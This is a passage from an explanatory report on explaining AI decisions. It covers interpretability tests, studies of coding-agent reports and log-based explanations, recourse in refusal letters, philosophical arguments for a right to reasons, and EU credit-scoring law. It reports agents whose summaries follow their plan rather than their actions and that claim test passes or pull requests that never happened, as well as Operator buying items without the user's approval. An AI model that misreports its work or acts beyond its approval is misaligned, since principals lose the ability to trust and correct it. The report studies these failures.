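These experiments measure how often a behaviour occurs across many runs, so they can identify only the probable cause of a single output. They also need the original model and prompt. An AI agent is harder to rerun than a chatbot because someone has to recreate the web pages it saw and simulate any purchases it might make. Some behaviour also has no concrete cause. Karvonen and colleagues limited their main test set to cases with a reasonably concrete cause, which removed between a third and two thirds of the candidates.

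Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. None of them helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits to a transcript would substantially change the model's behaviour. One tool answers questions about the internal activity, another describes it in prose, and the third breaks it down into labelled features. They gave Opus a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. With the transcript alone, Opus had an 81.4% chance of rating an edit that mattered above one that did not. With a tool, the figure was between 80.8% and 81.2%.

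The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The prose tool stated the causal link for 3 of the 479 edits that had an effect. In one case, Gemma had looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user never mentioned, because the name was a default setting in an unrelated tool. The prose descriptions referred to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default did not matter. Similar tools have worked well in earlier studies where researchers had trained an odd habit into a model, but such training leaves more conspicuous traces. The test excluded methods that alter a model's internal activity, because they come close to running the experiment itself. For now, a provider that cites one of these tools' output as the reason for a decision should support it with an experiment.

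### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on their experiments. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour, and trained it on the measured result. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such questions, then tested it on a new task. The model judged posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, to which a user had added an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said its verdict would change if the opinion were removed. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it had not. A much larger Qwen model improved less, recognising only 11% of the cases where the opinion mattered.

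On new cases from the main investigations, both trained models did about as well as Opus did by reading the same transcripts. To test whether a model has inside knowledge of itself, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. But in a narrower test with planted hints, Li and colleagues found that the same two models were better at predicting themselves than each other, so the question is still open.

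Predicting the effect of a given edit has limited use, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. A principal would rather have a model that produces the right explanation on its own. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to do that, but the explanations were often wrong, despite being specific and confident. They helped weaker models predict what the explained model would do, but stronger models predicted better from the transcript alone. People might be misled in the same way, since most of us would ask for a detailed and confident explanation.

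### What agents leave out of their reports

An AI agent that finishes a long task usually writes its principal a summary. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined how much of the work such summaries include. They analysed 5,851 sessions, comprising 355,942 tool calls, in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the execution log and the final report.

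On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. A summary is expected to be shorter than the log, and a typical session had 59 actions while a typical report made four claims. But the reports also gave readers little basis for inferring the rest. When another language model used only the report to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so a developer cannot treat a less complete report as a warning sign.

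The researchers also examined whether reports follow what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They sorted every planned, logged and reported action into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

repair = *C*(report, plan) − *C*(report, log)

where *C* is the largest share of the report's actions that appears in the same order in the other record. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests, and then reports an edit and a test run. Both reported actions match the plan and only one matches the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive number means that the report is closer to the plan.

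Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from how the score is calculated. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the score cannot be positive. The sessions that departed furthest are better evidence, because their scores were mostly positive, which would be impossible if their reports had stuck to the log. The study does not show why this happens. An agent may simply base its summary on the plan because the plan is a convenient outline of the task.

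Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the claims were unsupported, but the measure failed. A language model compared the claims with the log and found no support for 35.3% of them. The researchers then checked 99 claims by hand and found support for 36, while the model had found support for 66. Agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they drew no conclusion from the 35.3%. How often coding agents make false claims about their work therefore remains unknown. Any company that plans to have one language model check another's reports could run into the same problem.

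In one of the hand-checked claims, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. In another, an agent said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes), but the log contained no such action. Developers most want to rely on claims about outcomes like these. To check one, a developer needs to find both the edit in the log and the step that verified the result.

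### Building the account from the log

A principal could read an agent's log to check its result, but most of the log doesn't help with this. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 logs of AI agents working on the web. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only about three of those contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and loading pages.

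Their software picks out the web pages that matter and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. If someone asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searches the wrong area, the user can see the mistake on the page and correct it there. Of the pages the software picked, 80.2% belonged in the account, and it found 86.3% of all the pages that belonged. In a study with 14 people, those who completed the task correctly finished faster with the software than without it. A user could still miss an error on a page the software left out, so the full log has to remain available.

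Another approach turns the log into prose while limiting what a language model can add. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, do it in stages:

1. Convert the log into a standard sequence of actions and results.
2. Have a language model divide the user's goal into separate requirements.
3. For each step, have the model propose which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence there was, with references to entries in the log.
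4. Have an ordinary program reject proposals whose references do not fit, and label any mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the evidence.
5. Have a language model put the resulting report into prose without adding anything.

One of the labels, "ungrounded", marks a requirement that the agent treated as settled without any evidence in the log. If the requirements for Operator's egg purchase had included the user's approval, that requirement should have received this label.

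To test the method, annotators worked through 32 logs by hand. The structured reports matched 81.6% of the annotators' entries on average, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the same form in a single attempt. Part of this gap reflects how difficult the form is, since one wrong detail made an entry count as wrong and 74% of the single-attempt reports scored zero. The finished explanations provide a fairer comparison. Human raters were satisfied overall with 97% of the explanations from the full method and 31% of those from a model that had only read the log. They judged 46% of the explanations from that model unfaithful to the log.

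All of these tasks involved answering questions using tools, and the method did worst, at 64.4%, on logs that mainly contained the agent's reasoning and few explicit tool calls. The method can explain only what is in the log, and it does not try to establish whether the agent's final answer was correct. Its main advantage over a self-report is that a reader who doubts a sentence can follow its reference back to the log.

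### When a true reason is no help

Organisations also use language models to explain decisions that the models did not make. A benefits agency might apply its eligibility rules with an ordinary program and have a language model write the letter. The exact reasons for the decision are then available, but the letter can still fail the recipient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests such explanations for "recourse validity", which means that the person could get approval for the same request by changing only the facts that the explanation cites.

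One test case is a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home that it could live in, and under the federal rules either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and cited the correct regulation. This is what happens if the family acts on different explanations:

| Facts the explanation cites | What the family changes | New decision |
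|---|---|---|
| Assets | Brings assets under the limit, keeps the home | Refused because of the home |
| Home | Gives up the home, assets still over the limit | Refused because of the assets |
| Both | Brings assets under the limit and gives up the home | Admitted |

Only the last explanation has recourse validity. In general, an explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. A single changeable fact is enough if all the reasons share it. For example, someone who lacks two permissions that both come with team membership can get both by joining the team.

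Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models across seven sets of rules, which covered food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. Among explanations of refusals with several reasons, 17,859 cited at least one true reason in full, but 37% of these would have left the person refused again. Explanations that cited a true reason were no more likely to provide recourse than those that did not.

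The five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave valid recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons, while the 11 smallest open-weight models did so in 23% to 70%. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the frontier models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every applicable rule raised the scores of all 14 open-weight models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

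Recourse validity is a generous test, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar V therefore had three of the smaller models tell people exactly what to change, and applied the advice literally. Following the advice led to approval for only 17% to 21% of the explanations. Some people cannot change the facts that matter, such as their citizenship. The study did not measure whether models tell them so, although that would be the most useful thing to say.

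The results show that checking a letter for accuracy is not enough. Three language models acting as reviewers rated the reasons as correct in 84% to 89% of the explanations, but those ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave recourse from those that did not. When GPT-6 Luna instead rated whether acting on the explanation would work, it had a 97% chance of scoring a valid explanation above an invalid one. An agency that owns the rules can do better by having a program work out every reason and give the list to the model. Three of the smaller models averaged 95% when they received such a list. The cases were invented combinations of facts, so the results do not show how often real applicants receive misleading letters.

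### What a principal can rely on

An execution log could establish that Operator ordered the eggs, what the order cost and that Operator did not ask for confirmation first. Operator's reported total of US$19.68 would need to be checked against the payment record, just as a developer should look for a test run before accepting that the tests passed.

The log would not show why Operator failed to ask. To find out, OpenAI would have to recreate the task with a simulated shop and run it many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of the request or the presence of a saved card. If far fewer runs ended in an unapproved order after a change, OpenAI would have a probable cause and something to fix. OpenAI could use Operator's own explanation to decide what to change first, but the explanation would not be evidence that the change mattered.

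The columnist could not have run these experiments, because users normally do not have access to the old model or its standing instructions. An independent reviewer would need both. If the provider has retired the model or did not keep enough of the record to recreate the task, the provider should admit that it does not know the cause, even though the agent would readily offer an explanation.

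## Which reasons people are owed

A lender that could explain a refusal might still ask why it owes the applicant an explanation. Preparing one costs money and may show people how to game the model. Some laws require explanations anyway, but laws can be mistaken, and a duty to give reasons doesn't settle which reasons to give. Philosophers have made four main arguments for such a duty, and each supports a somewhat different kind of explanation.

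### Looking after one's own interests

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats something as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes no cost that anyone could reasonably reject. Her argument has five steps:

1. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". It consists of having a say in the rules, being able to plan around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected.
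2. This interest is weighty in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Private companies count if they distribute something as important as credit.
3. Opaque decisions threaten the interest. Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools in 2009 and introduced a complex proprietary model to rate teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.
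4. People need reasons to protect the interest, because mere evidence of wrongdoing is not enough.
5. Institutions can provide reasons at a tolerable cost.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Vredenburgh supports it with the case of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, who never received an explanation. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family. But a lawyer would also want to know why the employer thought the test was relevant, which weakens the objection that applicants need lawyers rather than reasons. Someone who loses a job because of her credit score, for example, can object much more effectively once she learns that the employer treated the score as a measure of trustworthiness, because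 that assumption is doubtful.

The problem with the fifth step is that a simple explanation may omit what matters, a complete one may be too complicated to use, and tailoring one to each applicant would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and say why the rules are appropriate, with free expert help for people who need it. She calls this a "normative explanation", but it is a justification and does not include the history of any particular decision.

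Vredenburgh points to a case in which a general explanation was enough. The Australian government looked for overpaid benefits with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a claimant earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. The algorithm would record $1,000 of income for every fortnight, and she might face a demand to repay benefits for fortnights in which she had earned nothing. Once the general method became public, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

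A general rule is less useful to someone whose file contains an error. An applicant who reads that the lender favours stable employment may suspect a mistake, but she will not learn that her file lists 12 months of employment instead of 120.

### What the public needs to know

Vredenburgh's argument is about the people an institution refuses. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community.

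Lazar begins with power, the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same to you. Software concentrates this power. American courts, for example, use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and the head of the company that makes it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Lazar's next premise is that such power conflicts with freedom, equality and collective self-government even when it does good. To be acceptable, it must also stay within rules, and the people who exercise it must have the right to do so.

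Lazar's argument depends on the premise that the community must be able to check whether power meets these conditions. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day, a stranger claiming to be a constable orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. Lazar argues that the town has given the constables no authority, because nobody can confirm who was appointed. He concludes that those who govern by software must be able to explain its decisions to a reasonably competent citizen.

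An earlier version, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, lists what they would have to explain, including the rules the system applies and the data behind it. The data matters because some of it, such as a person's browsing history, should not affect her credit. Citizens should also be able to find out who authorised the people who built the system, and whether a trivial change in the data or an equally good model would have reversed a decision.

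Lazar requires only that an explanation can be given on demand, not that every decision comes with one, and an account of the whole system may be enough. A regulator might therefore receive a full account while a refused applicant receives none, and Lazar accepts that someone whose treatment was right in substance often has no valid complaint of their own. The argument also fits governments better than lenders, because one lender among many hardly governs anyone, though a credit agency whose scores most lenders rely on comes closer to doing so.

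### Acceptable reasons and proper consideration

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that a company usually cannot justify its scoring system by saying that applicants accepted it when they applied. People often do not know when or how a company uses an automated system, and they cannot reasonably be expected to go without something that only one provider offers. The paper turns instead to "public reason", which Reuben Binns had applied to algorithms in 2018.

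According to the argument from public reason, people disagree deeply about religion, morality and how to live, so those with power over them should rely on principles that people with different outlooks can share. Automated systems contain judgements about what counts as evidence and which outcomes matter, so the same requirement applies to them. Binns, quoted by Huang and Grote, writes that decisions must be "justifiable by common principles". A benefits agency could defend a model that identified people in urgent need, but not one that ranked unmarried parents lower because the agency's director disapproved of them. The requirement excludes some bad reasons, but it would not settle whether a lender should require an 83% or a 90% chance of repayment, since reasonable people could defend either.

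Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that anyone making an important decision about a person owes it to her to consider her case properly. This involves duties about evidence, such as being accurate, not ignoring available information and excluding information that it would be wrong to consider. It also involves practical duties, including duties about the rule that turns evidence into a decision. Decision-makers who use automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and Grant and colleagues think this weighs heavily against using opaque systems. A lender that cannot tell what its model relied on will find it hard to know whether it has considered an applicant properly.

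On this argument, unlike the others, a person can be wronged before anyone asks for a reason, even when the decision is correct. A lender that never reads an applicant's letter about a late payment has failed her, even if the letter would have made no difference. An honest explanation afterwards would reveal the failure but not repair it.

### Objections to a right to reasons

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that critics apply a double standard and expect too much of automated decisions, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and may sincerely give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with her distrust.

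Vredenburgh largely avoids this objection because her argument also covers human bureaucracies. Her opening example is Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and execute without telling him the charge. It is also reasonable to ask more of software in some respects. A reviewer can rerun a model with one fact changed, which is impossible with a loan officer, and one bad reason in a model can affect everyone the lender assesses. Zerilli and colleagues' point does apply to demands for the complete causal history of a decision, since no human institution has ever supplied that.

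Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations the moral arguments call for are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. According to Huang and Grote, one of her concerns is that the available explanations can miss what made the difference. She considers focusing on outcomes instead. A regulator could compare how often the model refuses different groups and how often the people it approves default, without understanding how the model works.

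However, outcomes are a poor guide to wrongful refusals. A lender learns whether the people it approved repay, but normally never finds out whether the people it refused would have. Vredenburgh's reply to the problem of extraction depends on the stakes. Where a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out systems that leave them unable to understand how to comply with the rules. For other important benefits, she would accept a more abstract explanation. On this view, the difficulty Taylor describes is sometimes a reason to give up the system rather than the right.

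Karlan and Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation in *No right to an explanation* (2025). According to a summary by MINT Research, with which both are affiliated, they hold that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote describe the underlying concern that a right to explanation could demand more openness than service industries, public policy or even science achieve, and so distort how institutions work. For instance, a benefits office that had to write a long letter for every refusal would have less time to process claims.

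Vredenburgh concedes part of this. She excludes low-stakes decisions, and thinks that people need less personalised explanations if lenders use a variety of scoring models. She adds that the better response to a shortage of opportunities is sometimes to create more of them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points to a benefit of having to disclose information, which encourages organisations to understand and validate their own systems. Some of the work of explaining is therefore work that a careful lender would do anyway. There is still disagreement about how many decisions are important enough to require an explanation. A refused mortgage or benefits claim seems to qualify, but Vredenburgh leaves open whether every rejected job application does.

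Grote and Paulo raise a more practical problem, which Huang and Grote summarise. Interpreting an explanation of a model correctly takes both statistical knowledge and knowledge of the field, and most people have neither. This is a strong objection to sending an applicant a list of SHAP values, but a weaker one to giving her reasons along with someone to help her use them. Vredenburgh gives the example of Indiana, which automated its decisions about who could receive welfare. People received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and could no longer call a caseworker, who might have told them that they had forgotten to sign a form.

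An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no applicant could. If dozens of people like Behm went to the same adviser, the adviser might realise that one personality test was excluding them all. But these advisers should be independent of the institution, because a lender's own employee would have little reason to look for the lender's mistakes.

### Justifying the model or the decision

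Grote and Paulo compare trust in models to trust in science. Most people cannot check a scientific result themselves, so they rely on institutions to ensure that competent experts have. Huang and Grote think of justification in this way. Experts test and monitor the model, and the public is entitled to know that they have done so to a proper standard. Dishaw disagrees and wants the reasons for the particular decision.

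A hypothetical lender uses a model that is right about 95% of past borrowers and makes errors equally often in every ethnic group. The lender refuses a freelance translator because her bank account shows ten months without income. But she has two reliable clients who each pay her once a year, and she would have repaid the loan.

On Huang and Grote's view, the lender can justify its use of the model with the test results. These are relevant because they show that the lender did not use a careless or biased system. But the translator would receive the same results if the refusal had been correct, so she cannot tell from them whether it was. On Dishaw's view, the lender has to tell her that it refused her because of the ten months without income. She can then show two contracts and explain why the usual inference does not apply to her.

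Huang and Grote would still give her a remedy, but they treat her complaint as a matter of contestability, which they separate from justification. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "justification" means. It still has practical consequences because, as they note, the burden of proof differs. Developers and lenders must show that a model is reliable, whereas the person contesting a decision must find the error in it. If justification includes the reasons for the particular decision, the lender has to do some of the work of finding that error.

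Administrative law gives Dishaw some support. Daly writes in *Responsive Reasons in Administrative Law* that the Supreme Court of Canada has gone furthest in requiring officials to give responsive reasons, which address the case in front of them. A private lender is not a public authority, but the translator would need the same kind of reason from either.

Reasons for individual decisions have limits too. A lender may reject an applicant because it correctly estimates her chance of repaying at 86%, which is below its threshold. She may find nothing to dispute in her own file. She can only challenge the threshold, which applies to everyone.

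A lender needs to justify both its system and each refusal. It can publish one account of the model, the threshold and the test results. When it refuses someone, it should also give her the reasons that applied to her, because the general account does not show whether the model misjudged her.

### Grounds in place of causes

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that lenders should give consumers legal justifications as well as technical explanations. He calls this "justifiable AI" and draws on the distinction between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge's mood or intuition may influence a ruling, but people expect the judgment to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not an account of the judge's thoughts or brain activity.

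Górski applies this to a bank that relies on a score from an outside agency. He compares the bank to a Polish court that consults an expert witness. The court rarely departs from the expert's opinion but is not bound by it, and its judgment cannot simply state that the expert decided the case. Likewise, a bank should not simply say that the score was too low. A feature attribution, such as the statement that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, would not help most applicants either.

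Górski wants a convincing account of the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument from these to the decision. He also cites European guidelines that call for explaining which categories of data were used, why they are relevant and how they affected the decision about this person. A lender might write to the invented applicant who spends half her income on debts that its policy limits repayments to 40% of income, that she already exceeds this limit, and that another loan would make her likely to miss payments. She could then check her income and debts, question the limit, or ask whether the lender had counted a debt she had already paid off.

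A letter like this is much more useful to her than a set of coefficients, but a lender can write one whatever caused the refusal. Suppose the model refused her because of her postcode. The lender gives a language model her file and the lending policy, and the language model finds the debt limit and writes the letter. Every sentence in the letter is true, yet the lender would have approved her with the same debts at a different address.

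Górski suggests that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation methods. Because such models can invent facts, he would add logical rules based on expert knowledge. Those rules might catch a false statement about her debts but could miss a true statement that played no part in the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a similar risk in government, where one AI system could recommend a result, another could write the reasons, and an overworked official could approve both.

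The comparison with judges is weakest when software writes the letter explaining a decision after the model has made it. Judges may rationalise too, but a judge who tries to write down her reasons may find that they do not support the result and change her mind. If the reasons in the software's letter are weak, the decision still stands unless somebody has the power to stop it and uses that power.

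A reviewer can test the letter by rerunning the model. One run lowers the applicant's debts, which the letter mentions, and another changes her postcode, which it does not:

| With lower debts | With another postcode | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | Her debts decided the case, as the letter says |
| Refused | Approved | Her postcode decided the case, and the letter conceals it |
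| Approved | Approved | The refusal depended on both, and the letter is incomplete |
| Refused | Refused | Either was enough, or something else was; change both together to find out |

The test depends on which facts the reviewer chooses to change. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a woman it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. Ten suspect facts have 1,023 possible combinations, so a reviewer is unlikely to try them all by hand. Passing a few tests therefore does not prove that the letter is complete.

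The reviewer should therefore check how the lender treated other people. If it approved 80 out of 100 applicants who spent half their income on debts, it does not really have a 40% limit. Citing the limit against this applicant is then an excuse, and the refusal needs another justification. If the lender applies the limit without exception, it would have refused her anyway. The refusal is then justified even though the model based it on a bad reason, but the lender still has to answer for using a model that scores people by their postcodes.

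## What the law requires decision-makers to disclose

A refused applicant who wants to know the real reason needs a law that entitles her to it. What she can learn depends on where she lives, whether a person took part in the decision, and often whether she thinks to ask.

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A decision is solely automated if software makes it without meaningful human involvement. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the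 person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) that regulators do not count a token review as human involvement, so a lender cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score without reading it. Breaches can bring large fines, such as Uber's €825 million.

Article 15(1)(h) requires the controller (the organisation that determines why and how a person's data is used) to tell her, on request, about any such decision-making. It must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for her. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR uses the word "explanation" for automated decisions only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding.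 In 2016, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the regulation therefore contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on the question in two cases about credit scores.

### When the score is the decision

The first case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a consumer known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse took no action. OQ went to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which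 asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the third condition, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The score is therefore a decision in its own right when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

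The court also worried that OQ would be unable to get the explanation she was entitled to if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because lenders generally do not have the information. The ruling closes this gap by making SCHUFA answerable for the score.

It also means that Article 22 prohibits the scoring itself unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their production. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA ruling to the credit agency KSV1870 in September 2025, finding that it had unlawfully used fully automated scoring to deny a consumer energy services.

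The phrase "draws strongly" is open to dispute. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain agency score clearly draws strongly on that score. If a lender feeds the same score into its own model with twenty other inputs, the agency can say that its score didn't determine the outcome, and an applicant would need the lender's records to prove otherwise.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

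The second case settled what the explanation has to contain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit was very good. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

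The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It then disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

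The CJEU, by contrast, held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because they cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The controller must provide this explanation even if the model is complicated.

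The court held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, because a complex formula is neither concise nor intelligible to the person who receives it. A detailed description of every step is inadequate for the same reason. A lender should still be able to send a formula as short as the invented one with three inputs, as long as the lender also explains what the numbers mean.

For profiling like CK's, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation exposes a mistake in the file only if it concerns the incorrect entry. The court treated the accuracy of the data separately. The opening words of Article 15(1) entitle people to see their data, so an applicant should ask for both the data and the explanation.

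The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender that refused someone because of her postcode cannot satisfy Article 15(1)(h) with a letter attributing the refusal to her debts, even if that explanation is plausible. In CK's case, if the agency had produced two different results, it had to explain how it reached the one that led to the refusal.

### Who weighs trade secrets

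Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see.

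A company can therefore no longer decide for itself that its secret outweighs the applicant's right. A forum that has the formula could also check whether the summary sent to her is true. She could rarely check this herself, because she would need the formula and other people's scores.

### What national courts have done since

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the outcome of each case to the national courts. Two weeks after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), advised the credit agencies' trade association in writing that a general description would probably not be enough and that the answer had to address the person's own case.

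PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes how, on 28 May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a different complaint. A credit agency had sent the complainant three pages of information and denied making any automated decisions. During the proceedings, it emerged that the agency had given companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good creditworthiness. The agency claimed trade secrecy but never identified the secrets or gave them to the court, despite the court's repeated requests. More than six years after the complaint, the court ordered the agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks and to say more precisely what it used the data for.

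Later rulings have made the right harder to use. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their scores were too low. A lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, because it was decisive for how such companies treated customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the order because nobody had established that the company actually made a decision about the man based on his score, and the mere possibility was not enough.

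The OLG München, an appeal court, took a similar line in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025). It refused an injunction against automated scoring to someone who had not shown that a decision rested largely on the score. These rulings follow the wording of Article 22, and they do not affect a person like OQ who can point to a refused loan. They are a problem for people who only suspect that a score worked against them, such as a customer who has no refusal to show a court because the shop quietly removed "pay later" from the list of options.

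On the same day as the mail-order ruling, the Austrian court held that general economic statistics do not become someone's personal data just because an agency uses them to calculate that person's score. PPC Land reports that the court left open whether an agency must disclose them under Article 15(1)(h) as part of the logic involved. An applicant whose score fell because of the average default rate in her district would want to know that, and an explanation that left it out would hardly describe the procedure actually applied.

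### Two newer European rights

Two other EU provisions, Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, cover decisions in which a person took part. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and classes credit scoring as high-risk. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
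|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
| **Who must explain** | The controller, which can be the credit agency | The deployer, such as the lender | The creditor |
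| **Content** | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive will probably help most refused borrowers more than the AI Act. It applies even if a loan officer had the final word, and it lets applicants ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision. The creditor must tell the applicant about the refusal without delay and, where relevant, that it used automated processing. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans over €100,000.

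Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In lending, it therefore mainly covers cases such as a mortgage decision that a person made with the help of a score. It matters more for job applicants and benefit claimants, whom the Consumer Credit Directive does not protect. The duty falls on the deployer, so the gap that worried the CJEU could reappear if a lender has only the score. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the system's provider to give deployers guidance on interpreting its output.

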